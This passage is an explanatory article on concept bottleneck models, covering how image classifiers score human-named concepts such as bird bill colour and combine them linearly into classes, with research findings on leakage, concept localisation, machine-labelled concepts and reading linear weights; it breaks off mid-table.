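# Do Learned Concepts Explain a Classifier's Predictions? How Concept-Based Classifiers Link Concepts to Classes

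## Concept-based classifiers and what a coherent explanation requires

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that first scores an input on a list of concepts, meaning attributes that a person could recognise in it, and then computes the input's class from those scores. A model that identifies bird species from photographs might score "black bill" and "striped back", and one that grades arthritis from knee x-rays might score "bone spur". Each score is named after its concept, whereas in most neural networks nobody knows what a given intermediate number stands for. Developers offer the named scores, together with how much each contributes to the class, as the explanation of the prediction.

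The design grew out of attribute-based recognition. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) aimed to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. They assembled over 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal to match an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each kind. A system that had learned the attributes from some animals could then recognise others from their attributes in the table. People supplied the link between attributes and classes in that system, but most later models learn it from data, so someone has to check whether it is right.

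Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, used concepts as a means of explanation. In its simplest form their model computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is how strongly concept $i$ is present in the input $x$, and $\theta_i(x)$ is its relevance to the class, which the model works out afresh for every input. Nobody names the concepts in advance. The network finds them during training, and a person has to infer what each one means from the examples that score highest on it. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to go with the diagonal strokes common in 7s.

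Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, returned to concepts that people specify. They took a modern network, resized one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and trained those units to match human labels. They called the result a concept bottleneck model (CBM) because all the information used to predict the class must pass through that layer. Research on CBMs took a few years to grow. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs and counted 2 each for 2020 and 2021, 6 for 2022, 11 for 2023, 33 for 2024 and 50 for 2025. Over 80% of the papers deal only with images.

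### From photograph to species

Write $x$ for the input, here the pixels of a photograph. The concept encoder $g$, usually a large neural network, turns $x$ into a list of concept scores, $c = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ turns the scores into a class, so the whole model is

$$y = f(g(x)).$$

The encoder is as opaque as any other network. Only the step from scores to class can be inspected, so most developers keep $f$ simple. A single linear layer is by far the most common choice in the papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed. It has one weight for each pair of concept and class. For each class, the layer multiplies each concept's score by its weight and adds up the products, usually with a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the highest total.

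Take a photograph of a Black-billed Cuckoo. The scores and weights below are invented, and the example has only three concepts and two species.

| Concept | Score | Black-billed Cuckoo: weight, contribution | Yellow-billed Cuckoo: weight, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| black bill | 0.9 | 2, +1.8 | −1, −0.9 |
| white underparts | 0.8 | 1, +0.8 | 1, +0.8 |
| yellow bill | 0.1 | −2, −0.2 | 2, +0.2 |
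| Total | | 2.4 | 0.1 |

A softmax, the standard formula for turning totals into probabilities, gives the Black-billed Cuckoo about 91%. The table shows that the black bill decided the prediction. White underparts have a positive weight for both species, so they may help to tell cuckoos from other birds, but they don't separate these two. A birdwatcher who sees that the bill is yellow can set "black bill" to 0 and "yellow bill" to 1, and the model switches to the other species. Researchers call this an intervention. A full-size bird model of this kind, with 112 concepts and 200 species, has 22,400 weights.

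The 0.9 in the table is a soft score: a continuous number, here a probability, which goes to the label predictor as it stands. Some models pass on the unbounded number from which the network computes the probability (2.2 corresponds to 0.9), and that counts as soft too. A hard score is a yes or a no. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define a hard model as one whose label predictor accepts only binary concepts. Their version does not simply round 0.9 up to 1. It averages over the possible combinations of yes and no, and gives each combination the weight that the encoder's probabilities imply:

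$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid c).$$

Soft scores usually give better class accuracy, and most published models use them. Their extra precision also allows leakage, where a score contains information that the true value of the named concept does not.

### The bird photographs

The standard test bed for these models is CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr and took 312 yes-or-no attributes, in 28 groups, from an online tool for identifying birds. The group for belly colour, for example, has 15 options. Crowd workers marked the attributes and the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph.

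A single non-expert judged the attributes of each image, and the answers are noisy. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow pictures are marked as showing black wings, every crow picture gets that label. They then dropped attributes that were present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112. Most later work on CUB uses this version, in which all pictures of a species share one list of concepts, whether or not the bird's legs or tail are in view. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-wide labels with the original marks for each picture and found that they agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. For the rest, the model has to reproduce a label that differs from what a person reported seeing.

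CUB test scores also call for caution, because some test pictures may have been in the model's pretraining data. Caltech warns that CUB overlaps with ImageNet, the large photo collection that developers often use for pretraining. Koh and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example consists of an image, its true concepts and its true class. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to fit $g$ and $f$ to these examples.

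Independent training fits $g$ to predict the concepts from the images and, separately, fits $f$ to predict the class from the true concepts. Once the model is in use, though, $f$ receives the encoder's predictions, with errors of a kind that were absent from its training data. Sequential training removes that mismatch. It fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces. Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

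$$\sum_{i} \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

The task loss $L_Y$ penalises a wrong class prediction for image $i$, the concept loss $L_{C_j}$ penalises a wrong score on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the task loss. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer. A very large $\lambda$ amounts to sequential training.

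Koh and colleagues obtained these errors on CUB test images:

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – |

Joint training closed most of the gap to the ordinary network without any loss in concept accuracy. Unlike sequential training, it lets the class labels shape the concept scores. The average concept error is not enough to tell whether this made the scores measure the bird's attributes more accurately or contain more information about its species.

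The gap does not appear in every task. The same researchers trained models to predict the severity of knee arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using 36,369 x-ray observations of knees and 10 concepts that radiologists had graded. The bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary network (a root mean square error of 0.418 for sequential and joint training, against 0.441), probably largely because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the severity grade.

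### When the concepts leave something out

A pure CBM computes the class from the concept scores and nothing else. This costs no accuracy only if the true concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the class. In symbols, the assumption is

$$I(y; x \mid c) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Once the concepts are known, the image adds nothing. Researchers call this the Markov assumption, and a concept set that violates it is incomplete.

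Havasi and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs whose concepts are "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so perfect knowledge of the two concepts leaves the choice open, and a hard model can only guess. They also propose a score for how complete a set is:

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}.$$

It equals 1 when the concepts capture all the relevant information and 0 when they capture none.

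An incomplete set of concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, cut CUB down to 22 concepts and trained an independent model, which got 47.6% of the species right. A second model used the same 22 concepts but added a side channel of 500 unnamed activations, which reached the label predictor alongside the concept scores. With an added training term that penalised class errors when the model received the true concepts, it got 73.3% right. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete concept sets normal outside the laboratory and argues that accurate models therefore need some route for the missing information. That seems right about accuracy, but it also means that the named concepts can only partly explain such a model's predictions.

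Whether the usual 112 concepts are complete depends on which labels are used. The species-wide labels give every species a distinct list of concepts, so the list identifies the bird and the set looks complete. But when Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers only on the marks people made for individual pictures, without the images, the best one named the right species 37.5% of the time. They do not treat this figure as an upper limit, because the marks are noisy and a photograph can contain graded evidence that a yes-or-no mark discards. Still, 37.5% is about half the accuracy that Koh and colleagues reported for their bottleneck models, and the concepts people saw in each picture cannot easily account for the difference.

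### Five conditions for a coherent explanation

Researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability for these models, as Knab and colleagues observe, and they measure it in different ways. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted explanations that people can understand immediately, relevance scores that match true importance, and similar explanations for similar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga lists accurate class predictions, accurate concept predictions, and class predictions that improve as someone supplies correct concepts. Neither list requires explanations to stay the same when a model is retrained, though retraining might produce an equally accurate model that explains the same input differently.

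Suppose a model labels a photograph "Black-billed Cuckoo" and gives the black bill as the reason. This explanation is coherent only if five conditions hold.

1. The score tracks the named concept. It is high when the bill is black and low when it is not, and it depends on the bill and not on some other feature that tends to go with it. Agreement with the labels is weaker evidence than it looks. On CUB, a model that recognised the species could look up all 112 species-wide answers and get every one right without examining a single body part.

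2. The class prediction rests on the concept. The score has to make a difference to the species that the model computes, of about the size that the explanation implies. In a linear model without a side channel, the weights and scores are the whole calculation from concepts to class. With a side channel, unnamed activations may do much of the work.

3. The association agrees with what is true of the class. A positive weight between "black bill" and the Black-billed Cuckoo matches the bird; a positive weight for "yellow bill" would not, even if it happened to help accuracy. The association need not be causal. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could predict arthritis well without being a cause of it.

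4. The associations stay similar when someone retrains the model on the same data from a different random start. One can compare the largest weights. In the 22-concept version of CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga found that two independent models shared on average 4.45 of the five top concepts for a species, where two random picks would share about one. That is a favourable setting, with few concepts and human labels for all of them.

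5. A person can use the explanation to judge or correct the model. This is a fact about people as much as about the model, and simulations cannot settle it. Koh and colleagues tested corrections by feeding in the true concept values automatically, and they say that firm claims about radiologists would need careful human studies. Such studies remain scarce, according to Knab and colleagues, and often test whether the concept names mean something to users, which is an easier question than whether the explanations help them decide.

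A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Koh and colleagues trained one joint model for knee x-rays with $\lambda$ at 0.01, compared with 1 in their main model, so training put far more weight on the grade than on the concepts. The model still computed the grade only from its ten concept scores, but those scores no longer aligned well with the radiologists' recorded values. Replacing all ten with the radiologists' values increased the error slightly. In the models with well-aligned scores, replacing two cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

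A network can also predict concepts correctly without using them to predict the class. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict the bird's concepts as a side task, from the same internal features that it used to predict the species. It had the lowest species error of all the models they tried, 16.2%. Such a network can predict a black bill correctly every time, but changing the bill score would not change the predicted species, because the network does not use that score to predict the species.

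## Whether a concept score reports the concept it names

A "black bill" score helps explain a prediction only if the score is high because the bill is black. That depends largely on where the developer got the examples of black bills. Human labels are now one of several sources, and many newer models don't use them.

### Where concept scores come from

Koh and colleagues train their concept encoders on human labels. This ties each score to its name about as directly as possible, but labelling the CUB dataset took almost 3.7 million annotations, and few tasks have comparable labels.

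A post-hoc CBM takes its examples from a different dataset. The developer keeps a trained network fixed and picks one of its layers, which turns each image into a list of activations $a$. To get a score for "striped", the developer runs striped and unstriped images from a concept dataset, such as the richly labelled collection Broden, through the network. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart by their activations. Its weights form a direction $v$, and the score of a new image is how far its activations extend in that direction:

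$$c_{\text{striped}}(x) = v_{\text{striped}} \cdot a(x).$$

The method doesn't require concept labels for the task images, but it assumes that stripes on a bird change the activations in the same way as stripes in the concept dataset.

Vision-language models make even the example images unnecessary. CLIP, the most common choice, has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in a shared space. It measures how well a text matches an image by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. In Label-Free CBM, a language model first lists concepts that should help to recognise each class. CLIP then scores every training image against the text $t_k$ of every concept:

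$$\tilde c_k(x) = \cos\big(e_{\text{image}}(x),\, e_{\text{text}}(t_k)\big).$$

The tilde marks a machine-made label. A new layer on top of a fixed network learns to reproduce these numbers, and a sparse linear layer computes the class from the new layer's output. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) point out in *Concepts from Representations* that language models' concept lists often include things nobody can see in a photograph, such as the taste of a food.

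VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's similarity with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a text describes and returns boxes with confidence scores. The label is 1 if at least one box for the concept has a confidence above a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. The boxes also let developers train on cut-outs of the image, so that the score depends less on the background. A simpler option is to ask a vision-language model whether the concept is present and use the probability of a "Yes" answer.

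Discover-then-Name reverses the order. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and afterwards uses CLIP to find a name for each feature. The concepts are therefore ones that the network represents, but the developer cannot choose them in advance, as Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) note in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*

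| Model | Source of the concept list | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original CBM | Experts | Human labels on the task's images |
| Post-hoc CBM | A concept dataset or a list of terms | Human labels on other images, or CLIP's text vectors |
| Label-Free CBM | A language model | CLIP similarities on the task's images |
| VLG-CBM | A language model | A detector's boxes on the task's images |
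| Discover-then-Name | A sparse autoencoder, with names from CLIP | The autoencoder's features |

A name given to a feature afterwards is a guess about what the feature responds to. De Santis, Tong and colleagues consider such guesses hard to validate, so in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) they advise against using the autoencoder's layer directly as the bottleneck when interpretability is the main goal. They name the features, have a model mark each named concept as present or absent in grids of 25 images, and train a new concept layer on those marks. Gong and colleagues have a multimodal language model describe the images that activate a feature most, turn the descriptions into candidate concepts, and drop candidates that are not visible or that describe only the background. They score a concept by the coefficient its text vector receives when a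 few such vectors are combined to approximate the image's vector. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from an existing pool of features and repeatedly adds the one that best explains the bottleneck's current failures. These pipelines produce accurate classifiers, but class accuracy is a poor test of the names. Gong and colleagues averaged 87.0% over 11 image tasks, against 87.4% for a linear classifier on the same CLIP features.

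### Which part of the image a score depends on

Even training on human labels doesn't guarantee that a score depends on the concept it names. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bird models as Koh and colleagues had and drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a given score. For "wing pattern", the marked pixels covered the whole bird, whether the training was joint or independent. For "leg colour", maps from three different methods all missed the leg. Further maps, drawn from pictures on which both models had predicted the concepts correctly, also highlighted areas outside the named part. The evidence consists of example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

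CUB's species-wide labels can explain much of this. When a branch hides the legs, or the bird looks different because of its sex or age, the encoder can match the label only by using something else in the picture. Another problem is that the labels assign the same set of concepts to every picture of a species, so a model that infers leg colour from the head makes no extra errors in training.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, used pictures of playing cards to separate the two defects. Each picture shows three cards. The concepts are the individual cards, and the class is the poker hand. Every labelled card is visible, so no label is wrong. In one version of the dataset, any three cards can appear together, while in another, each type of hand always consists of the same three cards, just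 as a bird species always has the same list of concepts.

The encoders identified the cards with over 99.9% accuracy in both versions, but they used different pixels. With random combinations, 70% to 80% of the positive relevance for most cards fell on the correct card. A network without concept training put 30% to 40% there, about what an even spread over three cards would give. With fixed combinations, the share was low for most cards. The two and the four of hearts, for example, always appeared together, so the pixels of either one were enough to predict both. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and the model learned to locate it. To locate the cards, the encoders therefore needed varied combinations of concepts as well as accurate labels.

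Furby and colleagues got less clear-cut results on chest x-rays from CheXpert, a collection of over 220,000 images whose training labels come from software that reads the radiologists' reports. With separate labels for each image, the maps for different findings highlighted different areas, often inside the outlines that radiologists had drawn. Yet even for the best finding, a little under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline. When the researchers kept only images with the same list of findings, the maps for all findings highlighted much the same area. Better annotation therefore reduces the fault, but it didn't remove it on real images.

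Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, changed the images instead of drawing maps. Let $M(x, j)$ be image $x$ with the part that belongs to concept $j$ blacked out, and $g(x)_j$ the score of concept $j$. They compared two effects on that score:

$$\big|g(M(x,j))_j - g(x)_j\big| \quad\text{and}\quad \big|g(M(x,j'))_j - g(x)_j\big|,$$

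where $j'$ is a concept located elsewhere in the image. If the score depends on its own part, the left-hand effect should be large and the right-hand one close to zero. They averaged each over concepts:

| Model and images | Concept's own part hidden | Another part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-Free CBM, CUB | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CBM, everyday scenes (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
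| CBM, synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |

On CUB, it made almost no difference which part of the bird was covered. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour when the tail was covered, which Raman and colleagues attributed to the colour of the body and head. A black patch is unnatural in a photograph, but filling the patch with an average colour led to the same conclusion.

The synthetic images contain triangles and squares, and the shape in one position is independent of the shapes in the others. Hiding the relevant part mattered far more here, which fits the finding about playing cards. The same kind of model did much worse when an algorithm searched for the change outside the relevant region that would move the score most. For seven-layer encoders, these changes moved the score by more than 0.9 on average, out of a possible 1. This shows that distant pixels can control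 a score, but it is weaker evidence that they normally do, because the search can produce images unlike any in the data.

Raman and colleagues also explain mathematically why concept accuracy does not expose the problem. Suppose that a predictor never uses the part in question but knows the values of other concepts. If $s$ of those values each occur in at least a fraction $\beta$ of images, and each goes with a particular answer at least $1-\alpha$ of the time, the predictor can achieve an error of at most

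$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The last term is the chance that no clue is present, if the clues occur independently. With ten clues that each appear in 30% of images and are 98% reliable, the error is below 5%.

### CLIP's errors about concepts

Models that get their labels from CLIP inherit its errors. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's score for a part depends on seeing the part. They chose a class that usually has the part and another class that never does. Then they compared the average score for the part's name in three groups of images:

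| Images | Usual class, part present | Usual class, part absent | Other class, part absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments (MonuMAI) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds (CUB) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which images without the part had a higher average score than images with it, so chance would give 50%. It compares groups of images and is not an error rate for single images. Taking the part away hardly changed the score, while switching to another class lowered it by 1.4 to 4.5 points. A high score for "beak" therefore seems to mean mostly that the image shows the kind of thing that has a beak.

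*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP's scores with human labels for concepts that experts had chosen. On CUB's 312 attributes, concept accuracy was 24.4%, while a linear classifier on the same scores identified the species correctly 75.8% of the time. On a dataset of animals with 85 attributes, the figures were 49.0% and 90.1%. Concept accuracy depends on the rule for turning similarities into yes-or-no answers, so these percentages are not comparable with the concept errors that Koh and colleagues reported. CLIP tended to assign the bird's main colour to other body parts as well. A mostly red bird with black wings would then get a high score for "red wings", which is wrong but still useful for recognising the species.

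Debole and colleagues tested whole models, including Label-Free CBM, VLG-CBM and LaBo, on three datasets with human labels. LaBo feeds CLIP's similarities straight into a linear layer. All the models used the experts' own list of concepts, so a poor list could not explain poor results. To measure accuracy, they used the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. Plain accuracy would be misleading for rare concepts, because a score that never detects a concept present in 2% of images is right 98% of the time.

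On some tasks the machine labels differed considerably from the experts' labels. In many cases the models predicted the class correctly even from poor concepts, and overall, class performance was not strongly correlated with concept quality. Debole and colleagues give the example of a face classifier that detects a necktie where there is none and uses it to tell men from women, which makes its explanation false even if its answer is right.

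### Dataset shift and systematic label errors

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, worked out when concept scores are inaccurate if they come from a separate dataset or from machine labels. They call a concept layer faithful if it has the lowest expected error against the true concepts on the task's own images. This definition covers only the scores, not how the label predictor uses them.

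If the concept examples come from another dataset, the danger is that the images differ from those of the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues borrow a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

Here $J_{\text{task}}$ is the expected concept error on the task's images, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the error on the concept dataset. The term $\hat d$ measures how much the network's activations differ between the two sets of images, and $\Omega$ accounts for limited sample sizes. Finally, $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single concept layer can achieve on both datasets, which should be negligible if the concept means the same thing in both.

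To estimate $\hat d$, one trains a simple classifier to predict an image's dataset from its activations. If its error rate is $\varepsilon$, then $\hat d \approx 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$, which ranges from 0 when the classifier can only guess to 2 when it makes no errors. When $\hat d$ is 2, the bound allows any error between 0 and 1, so it cannot predict how bad the scores will be. It can still help rank concept datasets, which requires no concept labels for the task.

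Machine labels raise a different problem. Write $\tilde c(x)$ for the machine's labels, $c^*(x)$ for the true ones and $a(x)$ for the activations. For a linear concept layer with a standard loss, the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would change the error) is proportional to the average of prediction minus label, multiplied by the activations. Training on machine labels continues until this average is zero for $\tilde c$. If one then substitutes the true labels, the predictions cancel and only the label errors remain:

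$$\nabla J^{*}_{\text{task}} \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes a(x)\big].$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every label error by every activation. If the result is zero, training on the true labels could not have produced a better layer. The result is zero when the labels are correct, or when the errors are unrelated to the activations and so average out. It is not zero when the errors follow a pattern. Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water, so the concept layer will learn to respond to water.

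They tested both ideas on Elements, a set of artificial images in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture. Label predictors can reach high accuracy even on random concept scores, so the researchers computed the class both with a label predictor trained on the scores and with the correct rule that maps true concepts to the 36 classes. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| What the concept layer learned from | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
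|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, visually unrelated images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
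| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The layer trained on unrelated images was 98% accurate on images of that kind. On the task, however, applying the correct rule to its scores gave the right class only 21% of the time. The trained predictor completely masked this problem by learning weights that worked with the faulty scores. Random label errors did little harm, as expected from the theory, but the labels from CLIP and Grounding DINO did a lot of harm.

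Concept accuracy isn't a perfect guide here either. The layer in the second row reached only 70%, but its directions almost matched the correct ones (a cosine similarity of 0.97) and the correct rule worked well on its scores. The cut-off between yes and no was probably in the wrong place. Grounding DINO's accuracy, by contrast, overstates how well it detects concepts. It often failed to detect them at all, but answering "no" is usually right because any one picture lacks most of the possible shapes, colours and textures.

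The estimated difference between datasets correlated strongly with the concept layer's loss of accuracy on new images: above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a comparison of CUB and Broden. That supports using it as a warning sign, although the second comparison involved only two datasets. The measure of systematic error is harder to use. Grounding DINO's errors had the weakest average correlation with the activations (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), which would make it the best labeller of the three, yet its scores gave by far the worst result with the correct rule. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that the size of the errors must be considered too, but measuring either their size or their correlation with the activations requires true labels.

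Geometric shapes on a white background are also a hard test for a detector that learned from photographs, so these accuracies are not a reliable guide to performance on ordinary images. Machine errors were also systematic on CUB's bird photographs. On the first 50 concepts, all three labellers made errors that correlated significantly with the activations, while randomly flipping 40% of the labels produced no such pattern.

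### What a few human labels can repair

If the errors are systematic, adding more machine labels of the same kind won't average them out, but a small number of human labels might correct them. Selvaraj and colleagues added a layer that adjusts CLIP's scores and trained it on a few labelled images per class. Concept accuracy on CUB rose from 24.4% to 63.5%, and species accuracy from 75.8% to 81.5%. However, part of the training pushes concept scores to be similar within a class and different between classes. This favours scores that follow the class, so concept accuracy could rise without the scores better reflecting what is visible in each image.

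Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, rely on the idea that a vision-language model can be wrong about single images and still place similar images close together. Experts label a small share of the images for every concept. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby known values and also estimates its own uncertainty, then spreads these labels to the remaining images. How much a labelled image with vector $z$ influences another with vector $z'$ depends on the distance between them:

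$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right).$$

The method learns the overall scale $\alpha$ and the distance $\rho$ over which the influence fades. A linear layer then learns to predict the class from the resulting scores.

On four datasets, this approach predicted concepts more accurately than models that rely on the vision-language model alone, even when experts had labelled as little as 1% of the data. Accuracy kept improving with more labels, and the uncertainty estimates were useful for choosing which concepts to ask the experts about next. The approach relies on images that lie close together sharing the concept. This may not hold for a property that varies between pictures of the same species, such as whether the tail is in view, because CLIP responds strongly to class.

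### Training on the evidence in the image

None of these repairs tells the model where in the picture the concept is. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, add that information. Their Evidence-Aligned CBM divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and computes a value for each concept $c$ at each patch $p$. The concept score is the average over all patches:

$$e_c(p) = w_c \cdot F(p) + b_c, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{256}\sum_p e_c(p),$$

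where $F(p)$ is the list of features at the patch, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ are learned. The map of values $e_c$ therefore shows exactly how much each patch contributed to the score.

Besides the usual concept and class losses, training includes three terms that use outlines or locations of the parts:

- A matching term makes the features inside the region of, say, the beak fit the weights for "beak" better than those for other concepts.
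- A grounding term rewards positive values inside the region and penalises them outside.
- A perturbation term blurs and scrambles the region and requires the score to fall more than when the same thing happens to another part of similar size.

The perturbation term is there because the features at one patch can contain information from elsewhere in the image, so the score may not depend on the beak even when the map peaks there. After training, the model needs only the image.

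Yan and colleagues used a concept trustworthiness score to measure whether concept scores come from the right part of the image. They find the point that contributes most to the concept score, centre a 90-by-90-pixel window on it, and count a hit if the window touches the annotated region. On six datasets, Evidence-Aligned CBM scored between 83% and nearly 100%, which was 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points above the best of twelve other concept bottleneck models on each dataset. On CUB it reached 98.4%, against 56.2% for a sequential CBM. Spatial evidence alone did not guarantee a high score, since ProtoCBM, an earlier model that provides it, reached 27.6%.

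Removing only the three region terms shows what they contribute. Concept precision in the table is mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank images with a concept above images without it. Each value comes from a single run.

| Dataset | Location hits, with and without region terms | Concept precision, with and without | Class accuracy, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 98.4%, 17.8% | 32.0%, 32.8% | 85.9%, 86.2% |
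| Objects and their parts (PACO-LVIS) | 83.6%, 39.9% | 88.5%, 88.2% | 88.3%, 88.6% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 99.9%, 64.8% | 73.2%, 73.4% | 41.2%, 40.9% |

Two models can thus predict concepts and classes equally well while one of them depends on the wrong part of the image. The table also shows that, on CUB, the region terms moved the evidence to the correct body part but did not make the model better at identifying the bird's attributes.

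The hit rates somewhat overstate how precisely the scores locate the named part. The window covers about a sixth of an image 224 pixels wide (16 patches of 14 pixels each), and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that near misses count as hits. The grounding term also trains the model on almost the same quantity that the trustworthiness score measures. A separate test partly avoids this problem by removing the region differently than in training. In that test, the concept score fell by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.10 to 0.84 for a model trained without the perturbation term. Removing other regions lowered it by at most 0.21 in either model. So the scores came to depend more on the named part, though only slightly on some datasets.

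Outlining parts is even more work than marking them as present or absent, but the model needs few outlines. With concept labels and regions for 5% of the training images, and only class labels for the rest, it had more location hits than every other model on all six datasets. Its class accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version's.

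## Reading concept–class associations from linear weights

An explanation also depends on the label predictor, usually a single linear layer whose weights are the concept–class associations. If $c_j$ is the score of concept $j$, the total for class $y$ is

$$s_y = \sum_j W_{yj}\, c_j + b_y,$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row per class and one column per concept, and $b_y$ is a constant for the class, called the bias.

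People read this formula at two levels. The row of $W$ for a class shows how each concept counts for or against that class in general. The products $W_{yj}\,c_j$, called contributions, show how much each concept added to the total for one input. The two readings can rank the concepts differently. In this invented example, the photograph shows half an orange in poor light, and both biases are zero:

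| Concept | Score | Orange: weight, contribution | Lemon: weight, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange peel | 0.3 | 3, +0.9 | −1, −0.3 |
| citrus segments | 0.9 | 2, +1.8 | 2, +1.8 |
| yellow peel | 0.1 | −2, −0.2 | 3, +0.3 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Orange peel has the largest weight for "orange", but citrus segments contributed twice as much to that class. Citrus segments contributed equally to "lemon", so they cannot have affected which of the two fruits scored higher. Subtracting the lemon contributions from the orange ones gives +1.2 for orange peel, 0 for citrus segments and −0.5 for yellow peel. Most published explanations list only the contributions to the predicted class, which would put citrus segments first.

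A concept's weights affect the prediction only through their differences between classes. Adding 5 to the weight of "citrus segments" for every class would raise all the totals equally, and the softmax would return the same probabilities. The sign of a single weight therefore means little without comparison to the same concept's weights for the other classes.

### What a score of zero means

The scores in the table are probabilities, so zero means that the concept is absent. Many newer models have no such natural zero. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, rescale each concept's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training images. Yan and colleagues standardise the scores of their Evidence-Aligned CBM in the same way. With $\mu_j$ for the average and $\sigma_j$ for the standard deviation, the old contribution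 splits in two:

$$W_{yj}\,c_j = (W_{yj}\,\sigma_j)\,\frac{c_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j} + W_{yj}\,\mu_j.$$

The first term is the new contribution, and the second becomes part of the bias. Here is the total for "orange" again, with invented averages and standard deviations:

| Concept | Score (average, standard deviation) | Original contribution | Standardised score | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
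| orange peel | 0.3 (0.5, 0.2) | +0.9 | −1 | −0.6 |
| citrus segments | 0.9 (0.6, 0.3) | +1.8 | +1 | +0.6 |
| yellow peel | 0.1 (0.5, 0.2) | −0.2 | −2 | +0.8 |
| Bias | | 0 | | +1.7 |
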